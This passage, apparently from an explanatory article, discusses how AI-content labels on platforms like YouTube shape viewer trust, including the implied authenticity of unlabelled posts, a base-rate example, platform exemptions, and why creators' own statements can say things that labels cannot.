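That response is reasonable for a fabricated war photograph but less encouraging for creators who hope a detailed credit will win back an audience. Even so, 11 of the 15 creators thought the effort of providing one would add credibility. The study had no group using ordinary labels, so we can't tell whether marking regions worked better than writing "AI-generated".

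### What a missing label implies

Viewers who are used to seeing labels on AI content may assume that an unlabelled post is human-made. This problem, called implied authenticity, resembles the implied truth effect in misinformation research. Altay and Gilardi cite earlier work in which fact-checkers' labels on some false stories made the unlabelled false stories seem more believable.

There is some direct evidence that people similarly use an AI label on an image to judge the claim beside it. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study by Höltervennhoff and co-authors in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But the labels also made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled images.

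A missing label is some evidence that a video isn't AI-generated, but viewers who treat it as proof will often be mistaken. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 videos are AI-generated, and platforms label 61% of them and no human videos. Of the 817 unlabelled videos, 117, or about one in seven, are AI-generated. If platforms label only a third of the AI videos, that share rises to more than one in five. Both shares are lower than the three in ten among all videos.

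Better detection would reduce these errors, but it could also make viewers more confident that the AI content it misses is real. An unlabeled deepfake is more convincing on a platform that labels nearly all AI content than on one that labels none.

Even with perfect detection, some AI content would go unlabelled because the rules exempt it. On YouTube, a video diary can have an AI-written script and a cloned voice without needing a label. A viewer who doesn't know about these exemptions might reasonably conclude from the missing label that the diarist wrote and spoke the words. YouTube could help by describing its label more narrowly, for example as a label for "realistic AI footage", so that viewers would infer less from its absence.

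Viewers who have learned that AI is common may instead distrust even unlabelled posts, as people distrusted human-written Airbnb profiles when they believed some were AI-written. Nobody seems to have measured which reaction is stronger among a creator's regular viewers. It probably varies by viewer, and the same label could make one person too trusting of the next video and another too wary.

### Labels and statements by creators

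Viewers can learn from an AI label that software produced some of what they see or hear, which they often can't work out for themselves. The label helps them judge where a performance came from and whether the events on screen happened, but it doesn't show whether the creator's claims are true.

Labels are even less useful for judging the other things people mean by "authentic". They don't show whether the person in the video agreed to appear in it, so an official AI version of MrBeast and a scammer's fake could carry the same label. Labels also don't show whether the creator means what the video says or had any part in writing it, which is the main question for many fans.

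A creator's own statement can answer these questions. The Spanish cook could write, "I said this in Spanish. The English voice is an AI copy of mine, and a bilingual editor checked it." Viewers would learn who performed the original, what the AI did and who was responsible for the translation, but they would have to take her word for it. A platform can sometimes confirm a label from the file, but it can mostly check only facts about the file, not the facts about the person that usually matter most to fans.
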